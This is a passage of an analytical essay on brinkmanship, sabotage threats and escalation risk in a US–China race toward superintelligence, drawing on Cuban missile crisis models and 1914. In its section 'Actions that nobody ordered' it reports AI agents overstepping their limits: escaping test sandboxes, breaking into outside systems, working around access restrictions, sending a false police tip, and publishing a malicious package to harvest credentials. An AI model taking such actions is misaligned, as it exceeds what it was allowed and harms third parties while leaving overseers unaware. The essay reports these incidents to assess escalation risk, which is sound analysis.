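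Winning is worth 1 to each side and losing costs 1. A nuclear disaster costs something between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own cost. Each side therefore has a one in ten chance of being one that would suffer less from disaster than from losing, and such a side never concedes. The daily probability of disaster starts at 1%, reaches 20% when the American blockade begins on 24 October, and then rises to 50% and later 75%. It is 100% on the last day because Dixit and colleagues assume that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not conceded.

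Solving the game backwards from the last day gives a threshold for each day, and a side concedes if its loss from disaster would exceed that day's threshold. The threshold falls from 9.9 on the first day to 1.2 on the last, so the most frightened leaders drop out early and only tough ones remain. For the same reason, each side's daily chance of conceding peaks at about 23% on 26 October and then falls, even though the danger is still rising.

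The paper reports a total probability of disaster of 58% for the whole crisis, or 53% up to 27 October, but these totals do not follow from its own daily figures. With those thresholds, each side has a 57% chance of having conceded by the end of 22 October, so the chance that both are still holding out is less than 19%. The paper also puts the chance of disaster up to that date at just under 19%. Even if every crisis that continued past that date ended in nuclear war, the total could not exceed about 38%. Multiplying the daily figures through gives a total of about 16%. Counting only the previous day's concessions and ignoring all earlier ones reproduces the published total, but it makes long crises look much more common than they are in the model.

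The lower figure averages over many hypothetical crises that end within days, whereas the real one lasted longer. If both sides are still defiant when the blockade begins, the model implies about a 35% chance of disaster from then on, and about a 47% chance from 26 October. These figures fall within Kennedy's range of a third to a half, but that was almost guaranteed because Dixit and colleagues partly chose the daily risks to match his estimates. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20%. He presumably meant the risk over the whole crisis, but the model uses that number for a single day.

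Other people at the time thought the danger far smaller. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young member of one of the working groups, shared his superiors' estimate of between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He later decided that the higher figures had been right, because he hadn't known how much control the leaders were losing. Dixit and colleagues call their inputs guesses. Their model is more useful for showing that governments more willing to stop tend to drop out earlier, so two that are still defiant near the end are likely to be the least willing.

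### A standoff at 2% a month

A confrontation over an AI project could last much longer than the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, at a lower level of danger. If Washington and Beijing kept their forces on alert while each demanded that the other halt its project, and every month carried a 2% risk of war, the chance of avoiding war for a year would be 0.98^12, or about 78.5%. The risk of war would therefore be about 21.5% over one year and about 38% over two.

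Neither government ever has to accept 38% in a single decision. Take the values from the earlier example of two identical states, in which each would gain 10 from its own dominance, lose 30 from the other's and lose 90 in a nuclear war. A government that gives way now loses 30. If it holds out for one more month instead, it risks losing a further 60 with a probability of 2%. It also gains 40 if the other side gives way in that month, since it then has 10 instead of losing 30. With *q* as the chance that the other side gives way, holding out is worthwhile if

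0.98 × *q* × 40 > 0.02 × 60,

which means that *q* must be above about 3%.

The same condition applies in the first month and in the twenty-fourth. Giving way in month 24 does not undo the danger of the previous 23 months, so a sensible government ignores that danger when deciding whether to continue. It considers only whether the rival has a 3% chance of giving way within the next month, which is easy to believe.

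Looking ahead gives a different answer. If a government knew that its rival would hold out for 26 months, it would have to run a risk of about 41% to win. That is more than the 40% resolve each state has in this example, so it should give way on the first day. A government carries on because it doesn't know how long its rival will hold out. The rival's persistence ought to stop it eventually, since a rival that has already held out for two years is probably not about to give way. A leader who has told the public for two years that victory is close may be slow to draw that conclusion.

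Suppose each government gives way at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between holding out and quitting. That rate is about 3% a month for each, so one or the other gives way in about 6% of months, and war breaks out in 2%. About a quarter of the time, nuclear war therefore comes before either government gives way, even though both have calculated correctly at every step and either could have ended the dispute.

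Doubling the monthly danger to 4% hardly changes this result, because each government then gives way about twice as fast. Powell reports that the economist Barry Nalebuff proved in 1986 that the same is true of the auction model. If crises become dangerous more quickly, states quit sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. This happens because states in these models care about how much risk they run but not about how long the crisis lasts.

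### What changes when one side is racing to finish

Time matters a great deal in an AI race, but Powell keeps the values of winning and losing fixed throughout the crisis, and notes that letting them change would make the game much harder to analyse. Dixit and colleagues also fix them, though their game has a last day. The steps below are inferences from these models. They use the same illustrative values and are no more reliable than those values.

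A state with the leading project gains from each month it stays in the contest, because its engineers keep working. In the standoff above, it needed a 3% monthly chance of winning to justify a 2% risk of war. Now it can win either by finishing the project or by outlasting its rival. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of finishing in any given month, it will accept that 2% risk even against a rival it believes will never give way.

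The trailing state has to raise the monthly risk to make waiting a losing choice. How much it must raise the risk depends on how close the leader thinks it is to success and on what the trailing state demands. The table assumes that the leader expects no surrender.

| Leader's chance of finishing within the month | Monthly risk of war needed if only the leader must halt | Monthly risk needed if both sides would halt |
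|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Certain | 40% | 10% |

The risk needed to back a demand grows more than tenfold as the project approaches completion. At 12% a month, the cumulative risk reaches about 40% in four months. That is the most the trailing state would accept in this example even for certain victory, so it can't keep up such pressure for long. If it also makes a believable offer to halt its own project, the needed risk falls by at least three quarters in every row.

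The trailing state may also lose its means of stopping the project. The leader could move the work to better-protected sites or spread copies of the unfinished system across many of them, and a finished system might help to defend itself. A government willing to run a total risk of 30% can spread it over a year at about 3% a month. If it thinks it has only three months left, it has to run about 11% a month to reach the same total. That leaves it little time to follow one of the main lessons that Dixit and colleagues draw from the Cuban missile crisis, which is to start with a small risk and raise it gradually while learning how tough the opponent is.

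The leader also knows the deadline and has a reason to hold out until it passes. A known final month would therefore be especially dangerous, because the trailing state would soon have to choose between defeat and attack while the leader would be almost safe. Anticipating that month could also lead the two sides to settle early, if the leader would rather accept a mutual halt than risk an attack by a rival facing defeat.

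The Cuban crisis had some of this structure. Soviet crews kept building the missile sites while the two governments exchanged letters, and Moscow expected to finish by mid-November. Kennedy had announced the blockade without a firm deadline, and his advisers soon realised that a pause favoured the Soviets, who were still building. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said, "A plateau here is the most dangerous thing." By 27 October the Americans were demanding an answer within 12 to 24 hours.

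Kennedy could photograph the launch sites and count the missiles, but governments can't directly observe how far a laboratory is from superintelligence. Even METR, with access to the company, could give only a wide range for how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Two governments could therefore be acting on different deadlines. If Beijing believes that an American project is three months from success while Washington believes it is three years away, Beijing will raise the risk sharply when Washington sees no reason for a crisis. Washington may take this for aggression with some other purpose and respond in kind. If Beijing instead thinks the project is further from success than it is, it will apply only mild pressure until the project is finished.

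Uncertainty about when the leader will finish also makes its resolve harder to judge. A leader that refuses to stop may care intensely about winning or may expect to finish next month, and the trailing state can't tell which from the refusal alone. It might hope to outlast a stubborn leader, but a leader about to finish won't give way in time. Reports of a failed training run, true or not, could persuade the trailing state that it has years left and can wait. The leader would then have a motive to exaggerate its setbacks, which would give the trailing state reason to doubt such reports.

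## What could take a crisis out of the leaders' hands

In the calculations so far, the risk of war is a number that rises while a crisis lasts. In practice the risk has to come from particular events, such as a radar fault or an officer who fires without orders. If no such event could lead to war, Schelling's threat would be a bluff.

### Four ways for a limited act to become a war

Suppose the United States destroys part of a Chinese data centre with a few conventional missiles, and both countries put their nuclear forces on alert. Neither government wants a nuclear war, but Chinese leaders might believe one had begun if their warning system mistakenly reported incoming missiles.

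In quiet times officers can usually dismiss a false alarm because a real attack is so unlikely. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If leaders put the chance of an attack today at one in a million, they should think an alarm about 99.9% likely to be false. If a crisis has persuaded them that the chance is one in a hundred, they should think the same alarm from the same equipment about 91% likely to be real.

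During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States hastily set up warning radars facing south. Pauly and McDermott, drawing on research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, write that these radars were prone to reporting incoming missiles by mistake, and that several false warnings occurred during the crisis.

Subordinates may also act without orders. On 27 October 1962, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. Such an act can start a war if the other side mistakes it for a government decision and retaliates. Even a direct order doesn't always restrain a commander. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force told Arthur Harris, who led its bombers, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris went on bombing cities, and in October only 6% of his bomb tonnage went to oil targets.

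A government may also misread a move that its rival did order, or mistake a stray aircraft for a hostile one. In 1983 Soviet air defences shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, after taking it for a spy plane. In the data centre crisis, Chinese commanders might mistake American bombers that took off only to show determination for the first wave of an attack. American planners might also cross a Chinese red line without knowing it was there.

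Finally, leaders or their publics may become too angry or frightened to stop. In February 1898 an explosion destroyed the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour. Two successive administrations had tried to avoid war with Spain, but the loss so enraged Congress that it chose war. President William McKinley later thought peace might have held "but for the inflamed state of public opinion". In 1976 an inquiry led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a coal fire on board had probably set off the ship's ammunition, so anger over an accident may have helped start the war.

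### Why a decision still comes between the incident and the war

The main objection, raised by Pauly and McDermott, is that after an accident or a false alarm, somebody must still decide to launch first. Even if one nuclear weapon goes off by mistake, nuclear war follows only if the other side responds with its own. Only a machine that retaliated automatically would remove the decision, and they think Russia has come closest to building one.

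The objection is easier to see if the risk of war, *q*, is split in two. Let *i* be the chance that a crisis produces a serious incident, and *e* the chance that a leader responds to that incident by starting a nuclear war. Then

*q* = *i* × *e*.

If an incident has a 50% chance of happening, and a leader would start a war after one incident in twenty, the risk of war is 2.5%. But a rational leader would never choose mutual destruction, so *e*, the chance that a leader starts a war after an incident, should be zero between two rational leaders. The threatener could then fly more bombers and cause more near misses without creating any risk of nuclear war. Powell drew this conclusion in 1985, writing that "there is nothing to be left to chance". His later auction model assumes what this objection denies, that the risk grows by itself as the crisis continues.

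Pauly and McDermott propose replacing Schelling's slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured, and can still choose to climb back up or go further down.

The Cuban missile crisis supports the view that leaders can keep control of a crisis despite incidents they did not order. On the day Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. The American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles under standard alert procedures. The shootdown, the stray flight and the false warnings make at least three kinds of incident that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered, and both leaders let them all pass.

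The objection is weaker when a leader has false information. A rational leader who is 91% sure that missiles are coming might launch first if that would save something. He can wait to see whether the warning was real if his own missiles can survive an attack, but waiting looks much more dangerous if he expects to lose them. The objection is also weaker when a government has given field commanders authority to use nuclear weapons, because the decision no longer depends only on the leader's good sense.

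### Chance inside the leader's head

Pauly and McDermott argue that brinkmanship is still possible because leaders are human, which keeps *e* above zero. In a crisis, people have little time and rely on fast, emotional judgement. A leader whose citizens have just died may want revenge even when it gains nothing. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. The same incident could therefore push one leader toward war and another away from it.

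Leaders can't be sure how the other side's leader will react, or how they will react themselves. The rival therefore has a reason to fear an irrational choice, and this fear gives the threat its force. On this account, a leader can keep full control of the armed forces and still pose a risk.

Leaders find it hard to exploit the fear that they might act irrationally. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace, as part of an effort to seem mad enough to use them over the war in Vietnam. North Vietnamese officials thought he was a calculating man pretending to be mad. If a leader really were out of control, rivals would gain nothing by giving way, because the leader might attack anyway.

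In a 2023 roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article, the political scientist Joshua Rovner doubts that such threats coerce anyone. He argues that leaders tend to overestimate how united and competent their rivals are, so they seldom believe that events have escaped a rival's control. He also thinks that a state which hints at accidents, instead of making a clear threat, reveals that it lacks resolve. Pauly and McDermott agree in principle but find the net effect unclear.

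The bias Rovner describes could make real incidents more dangerous. A Chinese leader who believes that the American president controls every pilot will take a pilot's mistake for a presidential order and respond as if to a deliberate attack. Such a leader would also discount the danger of accidents before the crisis, when fear of them might have prevented it. The side making the threat would therefore risk war and gain little influence.

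There is also evidence that leaders fear uncontrolled escalation. Janice Gross Stein, another contributor to the roundtable, describes how the Biden administration decided not to commit American forces to Ukraine as a Russian invasion became likely. The president said direct combat between Americans and Russians could escalate to a third world war. Stein concludes that Russia didn't need to make an explicit threat.

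Rovner also points out that eight decades have passed without a nuclear war, perhaps because leaders are afraid of the weapons. That record makes a large *e* unlikely but can't rule out a small one. If there had been fifty serious nuclear crises, each with a 2% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 36%. At 5% per crisis, it would have been about 8%. The threats considered in earlier sections depend on risks of a few per cent, and the record is too short to show whether crises carry risks of that size.

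### Did leaders lose control in July 1914?

There were many more great wars before 1945, but in 1990 the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one of them, the First World War, and that the evidence from that case is poor. Jacques Hymans, who introduced the roundtable on Pauly and McDermott, sees their emphasis on choice as continuing Trachtenberg's argument.

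In the account of 1914 that Trachtenberg disputed, which the historian A. J. P. Taylor called "war by timetable", military plans left diplomats too little time. Each army wanted to mobilise before its enemy, so one country's mobilisation pushed the next to follow. Van Evera (1984) traces the hurry to Europeans' growing but mistaken belief that attackers would win short, decisive wars, when machine guns, barbed wire and railways increasingly favoured defenders. A belief that the first state to reach superintelligence wins everything could create the same hurry, even if it is false.

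Trachtenberg answered that leaders knew what they were doing: "There had been no 'loss of control,' only an abdication of control". In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up the search for peace after weeks of strain and let events take their course.

Historians who reject much of Trachtenberg's work agree with him that leaders made choices. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. Stephen Schuker takes a similar view. Trachtenberg replies to the general case against Germany that French and Russian leaders were thinking along the same lines. The three historians disagree about who deserves the blame, but none of them describes armies or machines dragging governments into war.

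Jarausch's view of the First World War, in *The illusion of limited war* (1969), falls between choice and accident. Bethmann took a "calculated risk" by backing an Austrian war against Serbia. He accepted that it might lead to war with Russia and France, and hoped it would split their alliance. The gamble failed partly because Russia ordered general mobilisation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare class this as an inadvertent-war view, although Bethmann took the risk deliberately.

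The July 1914 crisis started with an act that no great power had ordered, the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne by a young Bosnian Serb. But about five weeks of decisions followed before the continental war began. Some were poor and reflected faults in the governments that made them, but they were still decisions. For example, the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings while trying to let the foreign minister know through informal channels how weak the army was.

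The case therefore counts against the idea that a crisis can escalate to war by itself. It does less damage to Schelling's argument if Jarausch is right. Bethmann couldn't control whether Russia mobilised, so from Berlin the decision worked like chance, even though Russian leaders made it. A threat that leaves something to chance may work even when each side controls its own forces, as long as neither knows what the other will do next.

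If Copeland is right, 1914 is not an example of a threat that leaves something to chance, because Germany wanted the war. Whether or not he is right, the leaders of 1914 could imagine winning. A leader facing nuclear retaliation has far less reason to choose as they did, so 1914 is weak evidence of how large *e* is today.

A leader who believes that events can get out of control will be careful, so even a mistaken account of how a war began may do some good. The National Interest's *The Great War* says that Barbara Tuchman's book *The Guns of August* was wrong to present the First World War as an accident, but that her theory was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

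### What an AI crisis would add

Threats against AI projects would create new kinds of incident. A training run can fail because chips break or engineers make a mistake, and a competent saboteur would try to make tampering look like one of these failures. As with the radar alarm, a government that expects sabotage will be quicker to see it in an ordinary fault. Washington would create that expectation by threatening sabotage, and it could hardly prove that it had not corrupted a Chinese model. The *Maine* is a fair precedent, but applying it to AI is an inference, because no government is publicly known to have mistaken a failed training run for an attack.

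The second new problem is that civilian data centres may also serve armed forces, which buy computing from commercial companies. In 2022, for example, the US Defense Department awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An attacker who wanted only to stop a training run could therefore cut off computing that the rival's forces relied on, and the rival might take this for the start of a larger war. Pauly and McDermott note that conventional attacks risk a nuclear response if they weaken the enemy's nuclear forces. Whether any large training site supports nuclear forces is not public, so the risk that an attack on one would lead to nuclear use is an inference.

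Attackers can also hit the wrong building. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident in 1999, during the war over Kosovo. China and the United States didn't go to war over it, which fits the argument that leaders can let an incident pass. But the two countries were not already in a crisis with each other, and an accidental strike on a military computing site during a crisis would be harder to let pass.

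Private companies could cause an incident that no government planned. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had reached the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the cause to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment connected.

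These break-ins are documented and came from routine testing. The idea that a foreign government would blame Washington for such a break-in is an inference, but a reasonable one given the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo. The American government might have no better explanation to offer until it learned from the company what had happened.

### Actions that nobody ordered

The newest source of incidents is the AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Published in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and should not have taken:

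- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool.

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

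An innocent instruction to an AI model can go wrong. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and on 18 July the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That delay was much longer than the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days.

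The three incidents from July look much more like hostile acts. In one, as Virtualization Review (2026) recounts, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. A security company's scanner ran the package, which sent the company's credentials back to the model, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, which would make publishing the package a real attack, but it concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets.

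Network defenders commonly treat a scan of that size as reconnaissance. If some of those machines were Chinese, and Washington had just threatened to sabotage Chinese AI projects, Beijing could well conclude that the attack had started. This is again an inference, because the record shows only that agents take such actions, that their developers may find out late, and that some of the actions would count as attacks if a person had ordered them.

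The incidents were rare, at three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, and they occurred in tests where the developers had told the model to attack something. Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, never coordinated with other agents and never hid the evidence. But Mythos 5 took offensive actions even when researchers altered the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. A government that used agents for real cyber operations would deliberately give them similar instructions, probably many more times, and at the same rate a million runs would produce about twenty incidents.

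An agent's mistake raises *i*, the chance of an incident, but *e* still depends on the human leaders who have to respond. Such mistakes are also a poor way for a government to make a threat, because it can recall bombers but can't control how often a private company's agents misbehave, and it may not know when they do.

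## Whether sabotage deters by preventing success or by risking war

An American threat to sabotage a Chinese AI project could make Beijing stop for either of two reasons. Chinese leaders might expect the sabotage to succeed, in which case they would be spending their money for nothing. A threat that works this way deters by prevention, which is a form of denial. Or they might think the project would probably survive, but fear that the attack and their own response to it would run out of control and end in war. Schelling's threat works through fear of this shared risk.

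To deter by preventing success, sabotage has to work, but it could deter even if war between the two countries were impossible. The saboteur can also stay anonymous. If hidden malware ruined every large training run in China, Chinese leaders might give up on such runs without ever learning who wrote the malware. Sabotage can deter by risking war even if it does much less damage. A missile that hit one of ten data centres would hardly slow a Chinese project, but it might frighten Beijing because it could lead to war.

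If a state held back, outsiders might not be able to tell whether it expected sabotage to succeed or feared war. Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development. They say this would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough power to sabotage it. Those conditions would help each side prevent the other from succeeding, but a government that feared war would also hold back.

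### A defence that rests on prevention

In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor identifying who carried out an attack. They argue that fear of sabotage can deter even if the victim could not trace it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the comparison is weak evidence about a contest between two nuclear powers.

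Hendrycks and Khoja treat the danger of war as a product of the race to superintelligence, and they want MAIM to reduce that danger. They accept that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, but think this would happen in any such race. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They propose agreed steps of escalation, talks and inspections to make these outcomes less likely.

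The scheme still involves shared risk. The last step on the MAIM ladder is wider hostilities, and MIRI points out that a state which threatens these has moved from denial to punishment. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if companies protected their projects well enough to defeat cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles, near the top of the ladder, would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Better algorithms and hardware could eventually make large data centres unnecessary, and then even missiles might not prevent a project from succeeding.

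Some critics describe MAIM as brinkmanship. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, contrasts a standoff of "brinksmanship, intimidation and enforced limits" with the restraint and resilience he prefers. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither superpower being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja don't ask states to raise the risk of war on purpose, so the label doesn't fit the plan as they defend it, though it would fit a government that found its sabotage wasn't working and kept escalating.

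### Why a rival may carry on anyway

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) challenged the logic of prevention in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a March 2025 commentary for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often advises the US government. They argued that even a credible threat might not deter, because halting would "entail essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts loses its programme anyway, whereas if it carries on, the sabotage might fail.

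The earlier example of two identical states shows how strong this objection can be. Each gains 10 from its own dominance and loses 30 from the other's. Suppose the victim of successful sabotage also loses 1 in ruined equipment, and Washington demands a Chinese halt while the American project continues to victory. Beijing loses 30 if it stops and 31 if it carries on and the sabotage succeeds. By carrying on, it risks losing 1 more for a chance to end up 40 better off. It will stop only if it thinks the sabotage has more than about a 98% chance of working.

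Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a low chance of success does little to discourage an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. The same is true of a bid for superintelligence. Frontier projects cost billions of dollars, so the extra loss may well be larger than 1, but a state that stops can't recover what it has already spent. Even if carrying on put another 10 at risk, Beijing would hold out unless the sabotage had more than an 80% chance of working.

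MIRI suggests that a high chance of losing a huge investment or setting off an escalation could deter a risk-averse government, even if the gamble looked favourable on average. But it also thinks fear or ambition could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Threats aimed at an intelligence recursion could still steer the state toward safer methods. A rival that protected its project while refusing to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions, and other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps".

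The argument about risky methods is the best answer to the RAND objection. A state that gave up only recursion could keep the rest of its AI programme, so it would lose less by complying than from an attack that wrecked its data centres. This answer is weaker if the state's leaders think recursion is the only way to achieve dominance. The argument about protection lowers the goal from stopping the rival to slowing it. Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what the sober next steps would be. Those steps would probably be more violent if sabotage had already failed, and the rival would have to fear the war they might start.

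An offer for both sides to halt changes the comparison much more. Suppose Washington promises to stop if Beijing does, and to press on if Beijing refuses. If Beijing believes the promise, it loses nothing in the example by stopping now. If it refuses and the sabotage works, it still loses 31, because its own project ends while the Americans carry on with theirs. It will therefore stop if it thinks the sabotage has more than about a 24% chance of working. The RAND objection applies mainly to a demand that one side stop alone.

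### Whether a risk of war makes up for weak sabotage

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do much more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier, undamaged version. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and even missile strikes never halted development. MIRI admits that the sample is small. It concludes that stopping a determined state would probably require broader punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

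To see whether that risk could make up for weak sabotage, let *h* be the chance that an attack ends the Chinese project and *q* the chance that it leads to nuclear war, which costs each side 90. If Beijing carries on and Washington attacks, Beijing can expect on average

(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *h*) × 10 − *h* × 31] − *q* × 90.

It stops if this is worse than what stopping would bring, which is −30 if it must halt alone and zero if both sides halt. Washington loses 30 if it does nothing and Beijing succeeds. It will carry out the attack only if

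(1 − *q*) × [*h* × 10 − (1 − *h*) × 30] − *q* × 90 > −30.

The table gives the results for four values of *h*.

| Chance that the attack ends the project | Risk of war needed if only Beijing must halt | Risk of war needed if both would halt | Highest risk at which Washington would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 34.6% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 24.5% | None | 25.0% |
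| 90% | 4.9% | None | 37.5% |

If Beijing must halt alone, adding a risk of war can't make weak sabotage an effective deterrent. If sabotage has a one-in-five chance of ending the project, Beijing would continue despite any risk of war below about 35%, but Washington wouldn't attack if the risk were above about 12%. As sabotage becomes less likely to succeed, deterring Beijing takes a higher risk of war, but Washington has less reason to accept one.

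If both sides would halt, a small risk of war is enough to deter Beijing. Sabotage with a 20% chance of success would deter it if the risk of war were between 2% and about 12%. If the sabotage had more than about a 24% chance of success, Beijing would stop even without any risk of war, and added risk would only make Washington less willing to attack.

These figures assume that Beijing believes Washington will carry out the attack, and that Washington doesn't expect Beijing to change its mind after refusing. Washington might accept more risk if it thought the first missile would make Beijing give way.

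### Reliability and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM can work as nuclear deterrence did. A government can see a nuclear attack coming, knows who launched it, and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive to retaliate. Sabotage of an AI project offers much less certainty, even apart from the dispute over which developments should provoke it. The victim could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere.

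Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. That is a good answer on attribution, since sabotage can prevent success even if nobody knows who did it, but it does not resolve the doubts about reliability. Half of a large nuclear arsenal can still destroy a country, while an attack that leaves half of an AI project running may only slow it down.

A saboteur might avoid the problem by attacking trust in the finished system. Delaney's later solo essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for sensitive military work. This would be a form of prevention, because a country would struggle to dominate others with a system its own generals distrust.

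Wildeford and Delaney also warn that AI could help attackers hide their role by imitating other countries' methods. In a comment beneath their article, a reader who defends MAIM objects that this confuses attacks *by* AI with attacks *on* AI projects, and that a victim could tell who had fired a missile at its data centre. Mueller also thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. He thinks smaller attacks might stay hidden, but would probably do less damage.

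Anonymity makes it easier to prevent a rival's success through sabotage but harder to deter the rival with a shared risk of war. A rival that doesn't know whom to blame can't easily retaliate, so covert sabotage lets the threatener do damage at little risk to itself. For the same reason, the rival has less cause to fear a war. It might blame the wrong country and start one anyway, but that danger would help the threatener only if the rival connected it with the demand to stop. A threatener that wants to frighten its rival with escalation therefore has to let the rival know, or at least strongly suspect, who is responsible.

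### The risk restrains the threatener too

A rival can use the danger of escalation to deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem for the credibility of MAIM. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders planning a cyberattack to disable an American project would have to consider that possibility, and a missile strike would probably be even more dangerous. They might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

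Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American strategy in which Washington would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthen its data centres, and make its progress hard for outsiders to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination on limits. The reader who defended MAIM beneath their article calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", because it could protect a project much as concrete would. That reader thinks the threat is plausible but destabilising.

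James Fearon gives a more general reason to expect such resistance in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that even a state with very advanced AI would gain only limited leverage over a nuclear power. A nuclear power can respond to any coercive threat by creating a nuclear risk or by using a few nuclear weapons, if the matter is important enough. If he is right, a nuclear-armed target of a sabotage threat can also use the danger of war as leverage.

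On the table's figures, the added danger would deter Washington first. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of ending the Chinese project and a 5% chance of starting a war. Washington would be willing to attack. If Beijing then promises to retaliate, and the promise raises the risk of war to 15%, Washington will no longer attack. Beijing faces the same 15% risk, but it would accept more than twice that rather than halt alone. Even if Washington had offered to halt too, and a 5% risk would have been enough to make Beijing stop, Beijing could escape the pressure by making the same promise.

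Beijing's promise to retaliate must also be believable. Retaliation in kind may be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might welcome an exchange that destroyed both projects. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess. The leading state would have to threaten something worse than an attack on its rival's AI, and the rival might doubt that it would follow through.

Mueller thinks the nuclear arsenals of both countries probably discourage large attacks on their AI infrastructure, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. But some attacks are surely too limited or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. Nobody, including the government that would have to respond, can be certain in advance where that limit lies. So the fear of retaliation restrains missile strikes much more than quiet tampering, and missile strikes are the more plausible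 source of a shared risk of war.

### Who has the last chance to step back

Schelling observed that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other the last chance to avoid it. Before any sabotage takes place, the state with the AI project has that advantage, because its engineers only have to keep working, while the threatener has to decide to attack. The threatener still has to make the next move even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this doesn't make it the aggressor. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so sabotage would be self-defence.

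A quick and successful attack would leave the victim to decide whether to begin a wider conflict. Retaliation couldn't restore the lost project, which is a reason to hold back. But if the attacker's project were still running, the victim could strike it to stop the attacker from winning. Mueller notes that a state sometimes carries out a retaliatory threat out of simple self-interest, and this could be such a case.

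Looking back at the RAND commentary, Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a conventional attack would probably have to continue over many rounds. Between rounds, the victim could repair the damage, retaliate or put its nuclear forces on alert. The attacker would have to decide before each round whether to continue, with the danger higher than before and no assurance that another round would be enough.

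The attacker also has to act before its rival reaches superintelligence. The RAND researchers warned that after that point the rival would have a veto over MAIM. They feared that uncertainty about how close that point was could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A government must also realise that it has a last chance to stop. *Against racing to AGI* warns that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". If Washington saw a large training run as ordinary business, it wouldn't treat a Chinese warning as the moment to stop. Beijing could then wrongly believe that Washington knew the last choice was its to make.

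### One analyst's estimates

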